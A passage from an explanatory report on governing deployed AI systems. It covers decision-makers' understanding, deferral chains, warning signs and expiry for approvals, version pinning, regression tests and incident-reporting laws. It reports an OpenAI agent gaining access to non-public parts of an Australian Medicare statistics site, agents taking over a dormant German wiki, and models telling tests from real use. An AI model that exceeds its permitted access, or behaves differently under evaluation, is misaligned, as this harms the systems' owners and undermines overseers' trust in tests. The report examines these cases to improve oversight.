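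Barrett and colleagues' main finding is that the method was "generative", meaning that the checks led the team to change the decision, the system and the argument. The trial can't show that the method caused those changes. Barrett and colleagues consider this kind of reframing typical in practice, so an experienced team might have done the same without any new documents. The method's inventor was also one of the people judging it, and the trial had no comparison team, no real robot company, and hardly any evidence about the proposed controls.

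They also sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would destroy humanity. They did not have time to write a personal statement for that decision, so the sketch adds little evidence about whether such statements work.

There is no evidence yet that the method leads to better decisions. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give 40 managers the same seriously flawed safety case, ask half of them to complete a personal statement, and count how many in each group approve the system. They should also give some managers a sound case, because otherwise a method that made people refuse every system would appear to work.

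### How far may a chief executive defer?

Barrett and colleagues leave open how much a decision-maker should personally understand. A chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. What would show that the chief executive's trust is justified?

A long chain makes this harder. Suppose the engineers put the chance that a system is unsound at 1%, and the chief executive would put it at 20% without their work. If she talks to them herself and is 90% sure that their reasoning is sound, her own figure is 2.9%, as in the earlier example of the redacted audit. Now suppose that she relies on the whole chain, that each of its three links has an independent 90% chance of being sound, and that she learns nothing if any link fails. All three are sound with a probability of only 73%, and her figure becomes

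0.73 × 1% + 0.27 × 20% = 6.1%.

With a threshold of 5%, she could approve the system after talking to the engineers but not after hearing about their work third-hand. The people in between can make the third-hand account more reliable by checking the work themselves, but if they only pass on the conclusion, she would do better to spend an hour with the engineers.

The person who decides can reasonably leave the statistics and most of the technical argument to specialists. It would be strange to leave them the purpose of the decision, the choice between this system and the alternatives, or the amount of harm the company will accept, because those are her job. When she relies on a specialist's work, she should be able to name the person who did it, say what that person would gain from an approval, and predict what would happen if the work were wrong.

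Deferring to others also doesn't help when nobody has the knowledge needed. One test for RobotCorp's decision-maker is to imagine learning that the technical team did not understand a risk she had accepted on its word. This could easily happen with frontier AI. If she asks the engineers why the agent behaves as it does, they may have to ask the developer, who can't reliably explain it either. Even if it was reasonable to trust each of them, she would still have no explanation, so she would need controls that don't depend on one.

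### Another form to sign

Barrett and colleagues want people to use the statement throughout a project, and warn against treating it as a "signing off" step at the end. That will be difficult to prevent, because a busy manager could ask a chatbot to write her statement, including two or three modest gaps for the register. The employer would then have a second document that nobody understands, though it would probably read better than an honest statement.

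Managers also have reasons not to be frank. If the software later rejects good applicants, a lawyer may ask why the manager approved it after writing that she only partly understood the safeguards. Her employer would have to treat an honest register as a sign of care, even after something has gone wrong, or managers will stop recording what they don't understand.

Understanding is harder to fake in live answers to someone else's questions than in a written statement. In the RobotCorp trial, the decision-maker would have marked several of their own tests, including the one on how their decision would change if the agent were used beyond what the safety case covers. An independent examiner would be better, preferably one the decision-maker did not choose.

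For a purchase that saves £50,000, our employer doesn't need 30 tests. A colleague who knows the file could spend an hour with the manager, ask her the five questions in the table above, and go through her register. If she gets the prediction wrong, the colleague can explain the point and ask her for a different prediction the next day. A larger organisation, or its regulator, could track how often managers fail at the first attempt. If none do, the questions are probably too easy.

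## Noticing when one no longer knows enough

An approval that was right when a manager signed it can be wrong two months later, even if nobody made a mistake. Four kinds of change can cause this, and different people notice each one first.

| What changes | Who usually learns first | How others can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model or its safeguards | The developer | A notice, a new version name, or different results when the deployer repeats an old test |
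| The deployer adds tools or users | The department that adds them | The manager finds out if staff have to ask her first. The developer hardly ever does |
| The surroundings change, for instance because applicants start writing their CVs with AI | Recruiters, or whoever else sees the results every day | Complaints, or regular checks on a sample of results |
| Somebody discovers that an old test was misleading | The developer, a researcher or an attacker | A corrected system card, a published paper or an attack |

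Changes by the deployer are easy to overlook because each looks small. Our employer might let the hiring software read interview transcripts in March, start using it at a second warehouse in May, and let it send rejection letters itself in July. The original approval was conditional on a recruiter reading the rejections, but by then no recruiter does, and nobody remembers deciding to drop that condition.

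A new finding can end an approval even if the system and its surroundings stay the same. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a researcher showed that the model behind the hiring software does this, the employer's 368 clean tests would be much weaker evidence than they were when the manager signed.

### Giving each assumption a warning sign

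The person who approves a system can prepare for these changes on the same day:

1. Record exactly what you are approving, including the version, settings, tools and users, and the assumptions behind the decision.
2. For each assumption, choose something observable that would show it has failed, and name a person to watch for it.
3. Set an expiry date, after which use stops unless somebody renews the approval.
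4. Decide which signs will lead to a retest, a restriction or withdrawal.

The housing association's safety case already lists three assumptions behind its claim that, over six months, fewer than 1 in 100 urgent emails will wait more than four hours.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Who watches | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Every email reaches the software without delay | An automatic test email takes more than 10 minutes to arrive | IT support | Staff read the inbox themselves until the delay ends |
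| B: Future emails will resemble the tested ones, and the software will stay the same | The software marked a tenant's email as routine, but the repair was an emergency | Repairs manager | After the first such email, she investigates. After the third, staff read every email while the association retests |
| | The version name changes | Contract manager | The association retests before relying on the new version |
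| C: Staff will be no busier than in the trial | A marked email is still unopened after two hours | Duty manager | She opens it or calls in help |

If ten urgent emails wait more than four hours, the top-level claim is false, no matter which assumption failed. The association should then withdraw the software if its old way of reading emails would do better.

The sign for Assumption C appears after two hours because by four hours a tenant would already have waited too long. The limit of three missed emails for Assumption B is also meant to give early warning. The association gets about 1,000 urgent emails in six months. If the software mislabels 1 in 1,000, the association should expect one miss, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. If it mislabels 1 in 200, which is too many for the safety case, the expected number is five, and the chance of three or more is about 88%. Waiting for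 a fifth miss would catch the worse software only 56% of the time.

Reading a random sample of the emails marked routine would be a much weaker check than using the repair records. If five urgent emails are among 20,000 routine ones, someone who reads 100 a week will probably find at most one in six months. Checking the repair records finds the mistakes directly, but only for emergencies that end in a repair.

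The approval should expire by the end of the six months that the claim covers. If the association starts on 1 October, its approval ends on 31 March, or on 15 February if the developer plans to retire the model that day.

Some assumptions can fail without any warning sign. If the association relies on what the developer says about its training data, it won't learn from its inbox that the statement was wrong. The association can only count this as a remaining doubt, choose an earlier expiry date, or ask the developer for written confirmation at each renewal.

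### When the developer updates the model

Customers can often choose a model by a general name, which the developer may later point to a newer version, or by the name of one fixed version. Choosing the fixed version is called version pinning. Kwon and Casper note that developers have a reason to keep the versions they sell stable, because customers need compatibility.

No model version stays available forever. Anthropic and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, described their retirement policies in documentation from 2025. Customers should check for newer terms before relying on these policies.

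| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Models with dated names do not change | Customers choose a version and whether it updates automatically |
| Retirement date | Published as "not sooner than" a given date | Also "not sooner than" a given date, typically a year after launch |
| Notice of retirement | At least 60 days for publicly released models | At least 60 days for generally available models |
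| After retirement | Requests to the model fail | The system moves to a newer version or stops working, depending on the customer's setting |

Microsoft's customers could choose to update when a new default version appeared, to update only when the old version expired, or never to update. The second option is less cautious than it looks, because it replaces the approved model on the day it retires, even if nobody has tested its successor. If the customer never updates, the system stops that day and everyone will notice, but the housing association would still need enough staff to read every email.

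The developer sends the notice to its direct customer, which for our employer and the housing association is the vendor. Suppose the vendor gets 60 days' notice and spends 30 adapting its software. If the association then needs three weeks to retest, it has nine days left, too few for a repair and a second round of testing. Its contract should therefore require the vendor to pass on any notice within a few days and to offer the new version for testing while the old one still runs.

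Pinning a version keeps only the model the same. The vendor can still change the instructions it gives the model, and the developer can change a safety filter or the computers that run the model. For several weeks in August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse while the version names stayed the same. Anthropic acknowledged in "A postmortem of three recent issues" that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

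### Repeating a fixed set of tests

A deployer can look for unannounced changes by running the same tests every week. Suppose the housing association collects 400 difficult emails, such as one that mentions a funny smell near the boiler. If the software mislabels 4 of them in September and 10 in October, the association has to judge whether it has got worse.

The totals alone do not settle this. Because the emails are the same each time, the association can look at those whose result changed:

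- If the original 4 still fail and 6 others have joined them, all 6 changes are for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 6 would go the same way only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6), so the software has probably got worse.
- If the original 4 now pass and 10 others fail, there are 14 changes, of which 10 are for the worse. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The software may just be erratic, which the association would also want to know.

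The association also needs to know how large a change it could miss. Suppose the old failures always remain, and the association raises the alarm only when at least 6 new emails fail, as in the first case.

| True failure rate on difficult emails after the update (1% before) | Chance of missing the change |
|---|---|
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

So the test would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate, but it would almost certainly catch a rate of 5%. If 1 in 10 urgent emails is this difficult and the software gets all the others right, a 5% rate means it misses five in every 1,000 urgent emails, which would make the association's claim false. The association could also treat 3 new failures as a reason to investigate, which would reduce the chance of missing a doubling to 24%. Investigating takes little effort, so the association needn't wait for strong proof.

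A fixed test can also mislead people about what has changed. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the model's usual answer had changed more than its ability. The housing association should include some routine emails in its test set, because otherwise software that labels every email urgent will get a perfect score.

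A good result on the fixed set doesn't remove the need for new tests when the version changes.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The following dates are in Australian time and come mainly from documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

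| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
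| 15 September | They confirm a vulnerability and take the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office is told | 92 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so a duty to give notice could not have helped during that time. It began the review only after the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier notice would have required better monitoring at OpenAI or the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

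The Australian government remained unaware for the next 29 days, though OpenAI knew. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The notice was unreliable despite the wait. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. But its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). If OpenAI had sent a short warning in August and a correction later, the agency could have taken the website offline a month earlier.

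The Australian government was partly responsible for the last nine days of the delay. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact and took a week to brief its minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the delay and for using a public mailbox. He had a point, but it was not unreasonable to send a security warning to a mailbox set up to receive them. Deployers and developers can avoid such delays by agreeing in advance on a named contact at each organisation and a deadline that runs from the day of discovery.

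OpenAI had meanwhile published its own deadlines in a voluntary framework of 16 September. It aims to publish simple cases of misbehaviour within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those where it may need to notify outsiders, so another Medicare case might have no deadline.

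Deadlines also depend on what a company counts as an incident. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki until Reuters reported it. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, though the wiki's owners might have classified it differently.

### Who has to be told

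The main laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but few require anyone to tell deployers. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of our employer's hiring software is the vendor.

| Duty | Who informs whom | Deadline | Are deployers told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Developer informs the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
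| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents with high-risk systems | Provider informs the national authority | Normally 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread cases | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 20: high-risk systems that break the Act's rules | Provider corrects, disables or recalls the system and informs those who supply or use it | Immediate correction | Yes |
| California's SB 53: critical safety incidents | Developer informs the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
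| New York's RAISE Act: safety incidents | Developer informs the state | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | No |

The duty in Article 20 is the most useful one to our employer, but it will not apply to hiring software until 2 December 2027. It also covers only systems that break the rules, and a model update that makes the software slightly worse at judging warehouse workers may not break any.

None of these laws would clearly have given Australia earlier notice. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it. If the definition had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia, but the report would have gone to officials in California.

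Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. There is no such duty yet. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider time limits for reporting, but the published review sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

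Duties to monitor a system after release vary even more. Under Article 72 of the EU Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers will also have to monitor them, following the provider's instructions. California and New York require developers to summarise the risks from internal use of their models every quarter and to review their safety frameworks every year. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between these reports. A developer could therefore change a model substantially in January without having to tell the state until the next quarterly summary.

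### What deployers could tell developers

A developer may be able to see the software's answers but usually can't tell which were mistakes. The housing association knows which emails its software got wrong, and our employer knows which rankings its recruiters overruled.

Confidentiality is one obstacle. Anthropic explained in its postmortem that the faults of 2025 were harder to investigate because privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. Our employer would have a similar problem reporting a wrongful rejection, because the best evidence is the applicant's CV, and data protection law may prevent the employer from sending that to a developer abroad. It could write an imaginary CV that produces the same mistake, but this might take an afternoon, and most of the benefit would go to other customers.

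Liability is a harder problem. If the employer writes to the vendor that the software has rejected 12 good applicants from one region, a rejected applicant's lawyer may later obtain the letter. Once the vendor has read it, it can't claim that it didn't know. The employer and vendor may therefore prefer a telephone call, and the developer may never hear about the problem.

American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme through which pilots and others can report safety problems. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator normally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. A similar body for AI could collect reports from many deployers and notice when a model fails in the same way at several of them, which no single employer could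 see. But applicants who were wrongly rejected have a right to compensation, and the body should not protect employers from their claims, so some employers would still keep quiet.

Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Until then, our employer can put a simpler arrangement in its contract with the vendor. The employer reports each confirmed failure with the system's version and settings, the number of similar cases that went well, and an example without personal data. The vendor replies by a fixed date and says whether other customers have seen the same failure.
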